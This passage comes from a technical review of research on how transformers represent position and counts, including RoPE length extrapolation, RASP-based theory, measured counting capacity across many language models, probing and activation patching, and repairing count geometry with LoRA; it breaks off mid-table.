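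The RoPE models had processed every distance up to 255 tokens in training, but they had never needed to copy across most of them. RoPE ties a head's preference to particular distances. This helps in the shift task, where the right distance is fixed, but may well hurt when the distance varies. Together, the two studies show that unfamiliar angles are neither necessary nor sufficient for failure.

The ranking also depends on the model's size. Small models without an encoding had trouble learning to copy even at the trained delays. The main results show the best of five runs, chosen by accuracy across all tested delays, though Nevermann and Gros report that the runs differed little. Training on a wider range of delays extended the range over which the models could copy, but less than proportionally.

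### When position is only the first problem

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on every sum of two two-digit numbers. With learned absolute positions, the model got 92 percent of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with extra leading zeros, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 percent. The longer format adds untrained positions at the end and gives trained positions new roles. For example, the equals sign is where the second digit of the answer used to be.

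Training on both formats raised accuracy on the longer one to 44 percent, but the model still could not add genuine three-digit numbers. In two-digit sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, so the model had learned to use it as a sign of a carry. Training on examples aimed at this mistake reversed the model's preference, while training on the same amount of other data did not. The model then often got the first two digits right and the last two wrong. Examples that paired correct upper digits with correct lower ones raised accuracy to between 54 and 70 percent, against 31 to 42 percent for a control. In a larger model with the same repairs, most of the remaining errors of this kind were in the tens digit alone.

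An analysis of the position vectors could have predicted the first failure. The later failures concern what the digits mean and how they fit together, and they became visible only after Shintani had repaired the earlier ones.

An older study, *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024), separates position from count more directly. Chang and Bisk trained small transformers on up to 50 items and tested them on 51 to 100. During training, they numbered positions from a random starting point to train every position vector. They also let the model's count start from a given number, which taught it the numbers up to 100 without showing it more than 50 items. The table gives the percent accuracy of four-layer models on the longer inputs.

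| Encoding | Count on from a given number | Count modulo 10 | Count copies of the current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 12 | 100 |
| Fixed sine waves | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Learned absolute | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| RoPE | 99 | 12 | 53 |
| Position as one number | 84 | 12 | 98 |

The learned absolute model had no untrained position vectors, yet it was right only about half the time on the first task. Chang and Bisk conclude that counts larger than any in training are a separate obstacle from unfamiliar positions. The RoPE model had scored 99 percent, but it failed when they made the test inputs four times as long as the training inputs. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of five runs, so they are upper limits.

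The best encoding for one task can be the worst for another, so no ranking of encodings by their geometry could predict all three columns. The RoPE models failed at counting modulo 10 even within the training range, and this failure does follow from how RoPE works. The task used a row of identical tokens, and the model had to find the first one because the positions started at a random number. RoPE rotates the queries and keys but does not rotate the value vectors. When all the value vectors are identical, their average is the same whatever the attention weights are, so the head's output carries no information about position.

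### Squeezing long inputs into the trained range

If unfamiliar angles cause a failure, bringing them back into the trained range may fix it. *Position interpolation* does this by dividing all positions by the same factor. In the two-pair example, dividing by 3 reduces the slow pair's largest angle at length 48 from 141° to 47°, close to the trained maximum of 45°. But the fast pair then turns by only 15° per token, which makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. Later methods, such as YaRN, mostly adjust the slow pairs and leave the fast ones nearly unchanged. YaRN also rescales the attention scores to counter the spread of attention over more tokens. *Jet-Long* (2026) lists this spread as a separate cause of failure.

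Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, give a more detailed geometric account. In Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo models, the keys in a typical head form one tight cluster and the queries form another, roughly on the opposite side of the origin, so most attention scores are negative. The first token's key lies near the origin, so its score is close to zero, which is higher than most. This token absorbs excess attention, and researchers call it an *attention sink*. As the input gets longer, RoPE rotates the points in each cluster farther apart. Past the training length, the two clusters overlap, other tokens get positive scores, and the sink loses attention to them.

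Wertheimer and colleagues derive two conditions for avoiding this. The clusters must stay partly separate at any length, and their overlap must peak within the training length, so that longer inputs never exceed it. They checked several encodings against these conditions using artificial points, then trained models on inputs of about 4,000 tokens. The last three columns show the 3-billion-parameter models' scores out of 100 on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and counting tasks.

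| Encoding | Clusters stay apart | Greatest overlap within training length | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | No | No | 46 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | Yes | No | 51 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fast rotations only | No | Yes | 28 | 14 | 5 |
| Fast rotations on half the coordinates | Yes | Yes | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| RoPE with YaRN | Yes | Yes | 44 | 45 | 40 |

Only the two encodings that meet both conditions hold up on longer inputs. The conditions can be checked before training, so this comes closer to a geometric forecast than anything in the shift study. The training length alone would have predicted the collapse in the first two rows, but not the poor scores in the third, where every angle is familiar from training. Wertheimer and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. For example, the fourth encoding dropped to 22 at 16,000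 tokens without rescaled attention scores.

*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) argues that rescaling only delays failure, because any method that gives each token its own position number eventually reaches numbers the model wasn't trained on. In its tests on models trained on sequences of 768 tokens, performance with YaRN did not stay level up to 16,000 tokens.

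Wu and colleagues identify a conflict that rescaling cannot remove. A head needs fast rotations to distinguish neighboring tokens, but these rotations can also reverse which of two tokens it scores higher when only their distance changes. Under certain conditions, beyond some length, the head cannot avoid both problems for a given pair of keys. Wu and colleagues estimated the two risks in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings, by taking queries and keys from ordinary test runs and calculating their scores at other distances. Reasoning tasks were more prone to reversals, and retrieval tasks with several keys were more prone to confusing neighbors. A developer could use these estimates to judge which weakness is likely to matter more for a task, but not to predict the length at which the model will start giving wrong answers.

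### Predicting success from a short program

Another way to predict length generalization is to examine the task instead of the model's activations. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. A program can transform each token separately or gather information from selected earlier tokens, but it cannot contain loops. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) defined a stricter version, RASP-L, that also restricts the use of positions. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not, for example, divide a position by two. They exclude such arithmetic because position vectors that support it up to length 20 may not support it at length 50.

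They conjecture that a well-trained transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. For example, to copy a list in which every token is different, the program finds the current token in the original list and outputs the one after it. If the list contains only a's and b's, the current token occurs in many places, so the program has to calculate the right position, which RASP-L programs can't do. In experiments, models trained to copy lists of up to 40 different tokens copied lists of 50 perfectly, while models trained on lists of two repeating tokens failed at longer lengths.

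The other tasks fit the pattern too. Sorting, finding the most frequent token and listing the numbers from one value to another all have short programs, and models generalized on them. Ordinary addition and *parity* (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) have no simple program, and accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to improve generalization on parity, by having the model write down a running parity and labeling the digits so that it could track its position. This version has a short program, and most models trained on more than 35 digits solved it at 50 digits.

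Zhou and colleagues used learned absolute position vectors and placed the training examples at random points in the context window, so every vector was trained. Without this step, their models would probably have failed like those in the shift study, regardless of the task's program. Chang and Bisk also object that RASP treats counting as a basic operation, although transformers have trouble learning to count beyond their training range. Zhou and colleagues' "counting" task has no items to count, and the model only has to produce the next number each time and stop at the right one.

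Failing to find a short RASP-L program for a task does not prove that none exists. C-RASP allows such proofs. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the totals, so they can check, for example, whether a string has more a's than b's. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) cites proofs that two tasks are impossible even in C-RASP[Pos], a version with some information about positions. The tasks are parity and deciding whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. The theory predicts that models will fail to generalize on any task that contains either of these, and experiments support this prediction.

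*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a length-generalization guarantee under an idealized model of learning, but leaves relative positional encodings to future work. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that C-RASP applies to transformers with no positional encoding and C-RASP[Pos] to those with absolute encodings. The guarantee therefore does not cover RoPE, the relative encoding that most large models use.

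Within its scope, the theory has predicted length generalization well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers can in principle express many tasks on which they don't generalize, and that C-RASP[Pos] separates these tasks from those on which they do. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages that C-RASP can express, and got steadily worse on the rest. The result held for different random starting weights.

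The theory can also predict generalization that does not occur. C-RASP can express a family of languages related to parity, so transformers should generalize on them, but in practice they do not. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) suggests that they might generalize only after an astronomically large number of training examples, and calculates bounds on how many are needed.

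### What each approach can distinguish

The two approaches are useful in different situations. For the shift task, Singh and colleagues point out that both encodings allow a solution that works at every length. A forecast based on programs would therefore be the same for both models, although only one generalized. In the copying experiments, the encoding was the same and only the task differed, so an analysis of the encoding could not have explained why repeated tokens caused failure.

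Knowing that a task has no C-RASP program isn't enough to predict the length at which a model will fail on it. Rotation speeds and attention shares can be used to calculate a number, such as the distance at which a preference reverses, but researchers still have to show that the model's answers depend on it.

Neither approach accounts for the effects of other training data. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained RoPE transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. Models trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. When training also included subtraction with up to 32 digits, some models could add numbers of close to 32 digits. Adding an unrelated task of the same length, copying the first number, did not help.

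The encoding and the addition task were the same in all these runs, so neither could have predicted the difference. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Cai and colleagues did find an internal sign of success. As training went on, addition tended to catch up with subtraction on long numbers when both tasks depended on the same attention heads.

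## Does the geometry of a count foretell where counting breaks?

Dai and Fan (2026) found in *Language models fail at extended rule following* that most models can't reliably count a row of 60 repeated letters separated by commas. The row takes up about 120 tokens, a tiny part of what a current language model can read at once. Models process positions this early in a text throughout their training, so unfamiliar positions are an unlikely cause of the failure. Counting repeated letters is therefore a good test of whether the geometry of the count itself predicts failure.

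### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan show a model a sequence such as "a, a, a", ask how many times "a" occurs, and tell it to reply with a single integer. They start with one letter, add one more at a time, and ask once at each length, with tools switched off. Only the exact number counts as correct. The November version of their study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, covers 205 models, or 296 cases when the same model with reasoning on and off is counted separately.

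Dai and Fan define a model's *counting capacity* as the length that best divides its results, with more than half of the answers right up to that length and fewer than half right beyond it. A model that miscounts 31 letters but is otherwise right up to 50, and mostly wrong after that, has a capacity of 50. The length at the first mistake would be a poor measure, because in 284 of the 296 cases the model was right again at some greater length.

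The median capacity is 50. The highest is 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, and Llama-3.2-1B, the small model that answered 8 for ten apples, has a capacity of 2. Median capacity rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while their median context window (the most text a model can process at once) grew much faster, from 128,000 tokens to a million. A newer model can also have a lower capacity than its predecessor, as when capacity fell from 622 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 in Opus 4.7.

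Dai and Fan tested 16 models on eleven combinations of item and separator to check that capacity depends on the model and not just on the letter "a". Differences between models accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between combinations for only 6 percent. The number of tokens per item explained almost none of it. Still, changing the separator could greatly alter a model's capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 370 with commas but only 42 with section signs (§). Repeated tests of one model can also differ by 20 to 30 percent, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

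A model's capacity and wrong answers are still consistent enough to identify it. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered Claude models under several names. All eight they scanned had a capacity of 460 to 480 and gave nearly identical answers. The operator later confirmed that the same model was behind all of them.

### How quickly accuracy falls

Under the error patterns derived earlier, accuracy should fall from 80 to 20 percent over a 26-fold increase in length if the count diffuses, and over a 2.3-fold increase if averaging moves neighboring counts closer together. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times each to measure the actual fall, and could determine its width in nine. The last column below is the third divided by the second.

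| Model | Last length with at least 80% right | First length with at most 20% right | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 205 | 216 | 1.05-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 396 | 426 | 1.08-fold |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 107 | 1.09-fold |
| o3 | 98 | 107 | 1.09-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 313 | 345 | 1.10-fold |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 | 391 | 1.13-fold |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 159 | 1.20-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 104 | 1.21-fold |
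| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 134 | 1.44-fold |

The median width is 26 items, or about a tenth of capacity. The fall may be steeper than these figures suggest, because Dai and Fan pooled five scans with slightly different boundaries and averaged each length with its neighbors.

Both predictions are far more gradual than the observed failure. With constant noise, failure within a 1.10-fold range of lengths would require the gap between neighboring counts to shrink as roughly the 17th power of the length. Averaging makes it shrink only as the second power. This is strong evidence against a simple averaging counter, though a learned code could lose resolution faster than averaging does. The evidence against diffusion is weaker, because identical letters produce no independent errors that could accumulate.

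Dai and Fan conclude that gradual drift does not explain the limit, but their appendix does not test this separately. They note that their two-part fit can't show how abrupt the fall is, because it has no term for the fall's width. The wrong answers are more informative than the steepness of the fall, which would not settle the matter because a small constant bias could also make the fall steep.

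### Constant offsets and round numbers

Many of the errors don't look like the slowly growing shortfall that a small bias would cause. Past its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers. The most common wrong answer from Gemma-4-26b was ten short. Other models switch to round numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from exact counts to answers such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000.

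Two of the six open models whose internals Dai and Fan studied made smaller errors. At least 80 percent of their answers just past capacity were within one item of the correct count, so drift and lost resolution remain possible explanations for their failures.

We would expect an error of exactly 100 from a periodic code that wraps around, but a code that simply repeated every 100 items would fail at 100, and Gemini 3.7 Flash counts correctly to about 350. The model also keeps track of the last digit. When Dai and Fan asked for that digit alone, the model was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. A code with several periods could behave like this, because an error in one grid module leaves the phases of the others intact.

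A simpler explanation is that the model leaves out a block. It writes a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and it could skip a block there. It makes a similar mistake when it only has to copy the row into a tool call. It copies rows of up to 420 items perfectly, but its copies of longer rows omit whole round blocks and are 50 to 200 items short. The error is unlikely to occur while the model writes the final number, because the error of 100 was also common when the answer had to be in words.

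The jumps to round numbers best match what happens at the end of a learned range, where answers can become erratic. We can't check this without knowing the longest row of repeated letters in these models' training data.

### When writing the count down helps

Reasoning made little difference to the capacity of most of the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without it. The median change was zero, and the middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. With reasoning on, sixteen of the models ran out of tokens before they clearly failed, but using results from a token limit four times as high would raise the median change to only one item.

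Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer or none. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible work. Some models wrote out a numbered list that no longer matched the prompt. In 96 traces the list continued past the true end of the row, in one case to 1,000, and in 125 it stopped at a round total. In another 140, the model recounted until it ran out of tokens. What a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these traces suggest one source of the round numbers.

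Written steps work better when the items differ. Claude Sonnet 5 has a capacity of 89, but it kept a correct running total through 320 listed additions and subtractions. The gains from written reasoning in Shan and colleagues' long-context tests also fit this pattern.

The same remedy works on short lists of words. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), three models that made many errors when they answered directly were right 97 to 100 percent of the time when they listed the items first. A forecast of where counting fails therefore has to specify whether the model writes anything before it answers and whether that text can refer back to individual items, neither of which can be read from the count curve at the end of the prompt.

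### The count inside six open models

The models that Dai and Fan examined internally have 20 to 120 billion parameters and capacities of 32 to 75 when they answer immediately. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt at four depths in each model, using only counts below capacity, and tested it on counts left out of training. R² was between 0.94 and 0.999, with typical errors of 0.2 to 3.2 items.

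These errors grew two- to sixfold from the earliest probed layer to the last. At most depths they exceeded half an item even in the middle of the range where the models count well. A linear readout alone therefore could not produce the models' exact answers, so the models must use more of the representation than the best linear readout does.

Dai and Fan then applied the same probes to longer rows. Up to capacity, the estimate rises by one for every added item. Between capacity and 1.2 times capacity, the earliest layer's estimate still rose, by 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models and by 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. The last layer's estimate fell in all six models, by 0.33 to 1.69 per item.

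The probes also leave their own training range at that point, so this may not be where the count fails. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. At every layer they show, its average estimate stayed near 10 for all the longer lists. Yet a probe trained on every length except one identified the missing length more than 70 percent of the time for lengths 11 to 14. The information about length was still present, and the flattening came from extrapolating a straight line beyond the data it was fitted to.

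A falling estimate could arise in a similar way, as it would in the three-neuron network if the activity kept moving round the ellipse past 12. A simple control would be to train the probe on counts up to 80 percent of a model's capacity. If its estimate flattened just past that point, while the model was still answering correctly, flattening would not be a sign that counting is about to fail.

### Moving the count

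Dai and Fan also tested whether these representations affect the answer. At the last token of the prompt, they shifted the activity along the probe's direction toward the value for another count. The answer almost never changed. In one model, even a shift of more than half the distance between the states for two real counts had no effect. The only exceptions were in the last two layers they tested in gpt-oss-120b, where extreme shifts sometimes produced a wrong answer, always the same one.

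This need not conflict with the line-breaking experiment. Gurnee and colleagues did change the output there by substituting another count, but they replaced all six dimensions of the curve in early layers. The probe's direction accounts for only 3 to 9 percent of the squared difference between two counts' states, so pushing a state along it leaves most of the old count in place. When Dai and Fan transplanted the whole state near the end of the network, the answer changed to match the transplanted state every time.

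Even a successful transplant at that depth reveals little about counting, because the part of the state that determines the answer lies in the directions the output layer uses to score number tokens. Dai and Fan got the same results when the models only had to copy a number or look one up in a short list. They also found directions that repeat every ten counts, as a wrap-around code would require, but rotating the activity in those directions almost never changed the answer and never moved it to the expected digit.

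The count is easier to shift while the model is still processing the items. For rows well below capacity, Dai and Fan changed the running count at every item from a chosen point onward, replacing the component for, say, item 20 with the component for item 24. They used several dimensions of the measured curve rather than a single direction. In three models the answer followed, though by less than the full shift:

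| Model | Change in answer per item of shift |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26b | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 |
| The other three | At most 0.08 |

A matched shift in a random direction did not produce this effect at the layers in the table. Dai and Fan tested only four layers in each model, so they may have missed the relevant layer in the other three models. In the models that responded, position along the curve influences the answer, as a geometric forecast would need. But past capacity, the same shift along the curve had no effect in any model. A rule worked out on short rows for how the answer depends on the curve would therefore have stopped applying at the lengths where the forecast was needed.

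### Did anything predict the capacity?

Dai and Fan observed the flattening readouts by running the models on rows that were already too long. They did not use internal measurements taken below capacity to predict where a model's counting would break.

They also measured how much higher each model scored the first token of the correct answer than competing tokens. In all six models, this margin first became negative at the length of the first mistake. That is almost true by definition, since a model that always picks the highest-scoring token goes wrong when another token scores higher. A more useful test would measure the margin at lengths up to half of capacity, extrapolate to the length where it reaches zero, and compare that with the length at which the model fails.

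The precision of the internal count doesn't look promising as a predictor of where counting fails. The best probe error for gpt-oss-120b was five times as large as that for Llama-3.3-70b, but gpt-oss-120b counted to 48 and Llama-3.3-70b only to 32. So a model with a more precise readout doesn't always count further, though two models are too few to establish a trend, and even all six would be a small sample.

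A geometric forecast would also have to outperform predictors that don't require access to the network's activity. Across 103 models with published sizes, the rank correlation between capacity and total number of parameters was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A general index of model capability did almost as well, at 0.66.

Dai and Fan based their forecasts on the models' behavior. They gave 29 models six further tasks with rows and grids of digits, such as counting the 3s after every 7 has become a 3. For each task, they predicted that a model's limit would be a fixed multiple of its counting capacity, using multiples from a pilot. Of 174 tests, 139 gave a definite limit, and the median limit was 0.91 times the prediction. The predictions were far off for some models. GPT-5.4's typical limit was only 6 percent of the prediction, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was three times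 the prediction.

In another test, with the analysis fixed in advance, models had to track four objects through a series of swaps. Across 22 models, the number of swaps they could follow without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.66 with their counting capacity. The correlation dropped to 0.31 when the five Anthropic models were excluded, so much of the relationship reflects differences between companies' models.

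### Short lists that fail in different ways

Models also miscount lists far shorter than the rows of letters above. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven open models identical lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to count the items. The lists contained common English words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. The table's third column is accuracy at lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy at 11, 13 and 15, across all kinds of list. The other columns cover only the lists of common words. The last column shows how often a probe recovered the true count when the model answered wrongly.

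| Model | Accuracy | Even minus odd (points) | Errors that were too low | Probe right when model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | +40 | 46% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | +39 | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | +36 | 75% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | +24 | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | +10 | 11% | 86% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | +5 | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | −24 | 99% | 96% |

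Four of the models tend to replace an odd number with a nearby even one. For example, on one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B was always right when the lists had 10 words but right only 5 percent of the time when they had 11. Llama 3.1 70B almost always counts too low. OLMo 2 32B's errors concentrate on a few middle-sized numbers.

A steady loss of resolution cannot explain why a model does better at even lengths than at neighboring odd lengths. The number of tokens cannot explain it either, since all seven models did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. The preference for even numbers already appeared in the Qwen base models and grew with instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

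The probe recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 7 percent after the researchers shuffled the labels. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the count usually survives and that the error arises late. However, many common English nouns are single tokens, so the probe could have done well by reading the prompt's length, the same problem as in Venkatesh's experiment with apples.

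Dai and Fan addressed this problem by mixing the target item with others and varying its number independently of the total length. Separate probes recovered the count and the length, in most cases along nearly perpendicular directions. The count probe was within one item in 43 to 86 percent of trials. The models' answers were exactly right in only 10 to 48 percent, even though every count was well below the capacity measured on identical items. A probe trained on rows of identical items did not work on the mixed ones, so even a complete map of the count curve for identical items would be a poor basis for predicting this failure.

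Similar errors can also have different causes. Reversing and halving the output of one late MLP layer corrected 20 to 25 percent of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models, but only about 6 percent in Gemma 2 27B, which shares their preference for even numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues recorded a rule in advance for predicting from the pattern of a model's wrong answers whether this change would help. The rule predicted almost no improvement for a new model, Mistral Small, but the change corrected 28 percent of the errors.

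### Counts that later layers override

Two of the four other small models in the study have a counterpart to the late MLP layer that Venkatesh found responsible for Llama-3.2-1B's wrong answer. The evidence comes from the *logit lens*, which applies the output layer to the residual stream partway through the network to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In each of the three models, the wrong answer became fixed 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network.

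The evidence that a later layer overwrites a correct count is fairly strong for Llama-3.2-3B. With ten repeated words in the list, the model's top-ranked number was the correct 10 after two late layers, and the next MLP layer changed it to 14. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number was 12 before the decisive layer and 8 after it. The correct answer was among the top five but not first. For that model, the claim that a correct count was overwritten depends mainly on the probe, which may have detected the length of the prompt instead of the count.

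The format of the list matters here too. Adding commas between the words restored the correct answer in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not in Llama-3.2-1B. The decisive layer responded to repeated words but not repeated digits. In a related result, Llama and Qwen models that count characters encode the correct number early and suppress it in later layers, according to Venkatesh's summary of *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026).

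In such cases, the count curve in the middle of the network could be regular and the answer still wrong. A forecast would need to include what the late layers do with each point on the curve. It is less clear whether the same happens in long rows of letters. On rows past capacity, Dai and Fan's best probes gave the exact count at most 11 percent of the time, which suggests that the count itself is lost. But they trained those probes only on shorter rows, while Ait Hou and colleagues trained theirs on data that included the lengths at which the models failed. The two results won't be comparable until someone trains a probe on rows past capacity.

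### A failure found through the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues used their knowledge of a counting mechanism to find a new failure. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they noticed that some of the heads that attend to the last newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a block of changes in listings of code edits. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning. The heads shifted some of their attention to it, and the model became less likely to break the line in the right place. Most other pairs of characters had much less effect.

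Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion. The result meets part of the standard for a prediction, because the mechanism pointed to a particular input that would cause trouble. But the reason to suspect "@@" came from where the heads attend, not from the shape of the count curve. The failure also occurs on a line of ordinary length, so it does not show where counting would break on a longer one.

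## Does repairing the geometry repair the behaviour?

A distorted count curve and wrong answers can occur together without one causing the other. If a model saw few lines of 200 characters in training, its count curve may be blurred at that length, and its later layers may also have had little practice using such counts. Repairing the curve can show which problem causes the errors, which measuring it cannot do. If the distortion is the cause, the repair should remove the errors, including at lengths not used to make the repair.

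Researchers can repair the geometry by training the model until its activations have the right shape, but this changes the weights and so may change much else. They can also leave the weights alone and overwrite some activations with corrected ones while the model runs. Todd and colleagues did both in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Training activations toward a circle

The first task was to answer questions such as "What month is four months after June?" June is month 6, so the sum is 10 and the answer is October. The 1,074 questions had sums from 2 to 96. The original model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it was right only 36.3 percent of the time overall.

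Earlier work found that Llama adds the two numbers as it would any others, instead of counting in twelves. Llama represents each number by its position on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle with period T, the number v belongs at an angle of 360° × v/T. So 3 and 8 are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, at 108° and 288°, but at the same point on the period-5 circle.

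The model's activations follow these circles only roughly. To bring them closer, Todd and colleagues trained the model with the loss

loss = mean term + λ × spread term

mean term = average over all v of |mᵥ − tᵥ|² / r²

spread term = (s/s₀ − τ)²

Here mᵥ is the average activation for the number v in the plane of the circle, tᵥ is its target on the ideal circle, and r² is the variance of the original model's averages. The typical distance of individual activations from their average is s, and its value in the original model is s₀. The spread term keeps s near τs₀ for a chosen τ. λ sets the weight of this term, and no part of the loss depends on the model's answer.

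The researchers applied this loss at layer 18, to circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the month and the number of months to add. They changed the model only at layer 4, using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to each chosen weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest size, they trained 55,000 parameters, while the model has 8 billion. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, on the correct answers. All training used sums of up to 24. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

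| Training | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 | All sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 36.3 |
| Answers, rank-1 LoRA | 100 | 68.2 | 30.7 | 54.3 |
| Answers, rank-8 LoRA | 100 | 78.0 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Answers, all weights | 100 | 78.5 | 42.2 | 63.2 |
| Circles, rank-1 LoRA | 96.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 73.3 |

Of the four methods, training on the circles was the least accurate within the training range and the most accurate on the largest sums. Ordinary fine-tuning often generalized only to sums about 12 above the largest in training, even when Todd and colleagues extended the training range.

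The advantage on large sums is less certain than it appears in the table, because the rank-8 result and the circle result are the best from many settings. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on sums of 25 to 36, training on the circles and training on answers both scored 62.8 percent overall. On sums of 37 to 96, they scored 45.9 and 44.7 percent respectively, compared with 25.6 percent for the original model. But when both methods used the same layer and rank, training on the circles scored higher on these sums in 73 of 85 comparisons.

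### Did the circles produce the gain?

Accuracy depended on the choice of target. It fell to 28.4 percent when Todd and colleagues placed the circles in random planes, and to 10.2 percent when they shuffled which number belonged at which point. Evenly spaced points on a line gave 60.5 percent, well above the original model's accuracy but below that of the unaltered circles.

Still, the circles alone cannot explain the correct answers to large sums. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, the numbers 7 and 27 have the same targets, but 7 months after January is August and 27 months after January is April. The model must use information outside the circles to tell them apart. Training on the period-2 targets alone, which show only whether a number is odd or even, raised accuracy to about 63 percent.

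A more direct test was to copy the repaired coordinates in all the trained planes into the original model for each question. Accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Copying the values along the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised accuracy to 68.9 percent.

Those 16 directions mainly hold the sum. When the researchers replaced the values in them with the average for all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5 percent, compared with 22.2 percent when they used the average for all questions that added the same number of months. Training the model to represent the month and the added number more cleanly had also made its representation of their sum cleaner, in directions that the loss did not target.

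### Training the character count toward a helix

Todd and colleagues did the same for line breaking, with a helix as the target for the character count. The ideal point for a count of v is

(cos(360° × v/155), sin(360° × v/155), v/155)

A count of 40 is therefore a quarter of the way round the helix, and a count of 120 is three quarters of the way round and higher up. The period of 155 comes from the original model's curve. Training used line widths of 20 to 150, so it covered slightly less than one turn. The tests included widths up to 300.

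The model's first predicted line break missed the correct place by an average of 13.5 characters in the original model, 7.3 after training on the helix and 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the difference between the two trained models came from passages with few earlier lines to show the line width. With five or more earlier lines, the difference was about 0.4 characters.

Todd and colleagues do not give a separate average error for widths above 150, but they show the errors on a heat map in which each cell combines a line width with a number of earlier lines. Training on the helix reduced the error in 95 percent of the map's cells. If the widths are evenly spaced, about half the cells lie beyond the training range, so the error must have fallen in at least 90 percent of those.

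This is evidence of improvement on longer lines, but only for the mistake of breaking a line too early. The test could not detect late breaks, because the passages already contained their line breaks. A model whose count stopped rising at 150 might therefore break longer lines too late without the test showing it.

The repaired shape did not extend to the longer lines. Training had shaped the curve only up to a count of 150. An ideal helix explained 93 percent of the variance in the trained model's activations for counts of 20 to 150, but only 34 percent for counts of 20 to 300, because the activations did not make a second turn in the three trained dimensions. The gains on longer lines therefore cannot come from a helix that continues correctly.

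### A better helix with larger errors

The model with the better helix also made larger errors than the one given ordinary fine-tuning on correct line breaks. The latter's helix fit was only 0.73, barely above the original model's 0.69, but its average error was 4.6 characters instead of 7.3.

Copying the repaired helix coordinates into the original model reduced its error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying coordinates from the model with ordinary fine-tuning gave the same result. At layer 5, where Todd and colleagues had applied the loss, the improvement was spread over many directions. Copying the 64 directions that differed most did not help, but copying 1,024 of the 4,096 recovered about two thirds of the improvement.

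The choice of dimensions may explain part of this. The researchers defined the helix with probes for the count and its position on the circle. Removing those three dimensions from the original model had little effect on lines within the training range but did more harm on wider ones. Removing the top three principal components of the count curve raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. So the model did not rely most on the dimensions that best fit a helix.

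We might then expect training in the principal components to work better, but it hardly worked at all:

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
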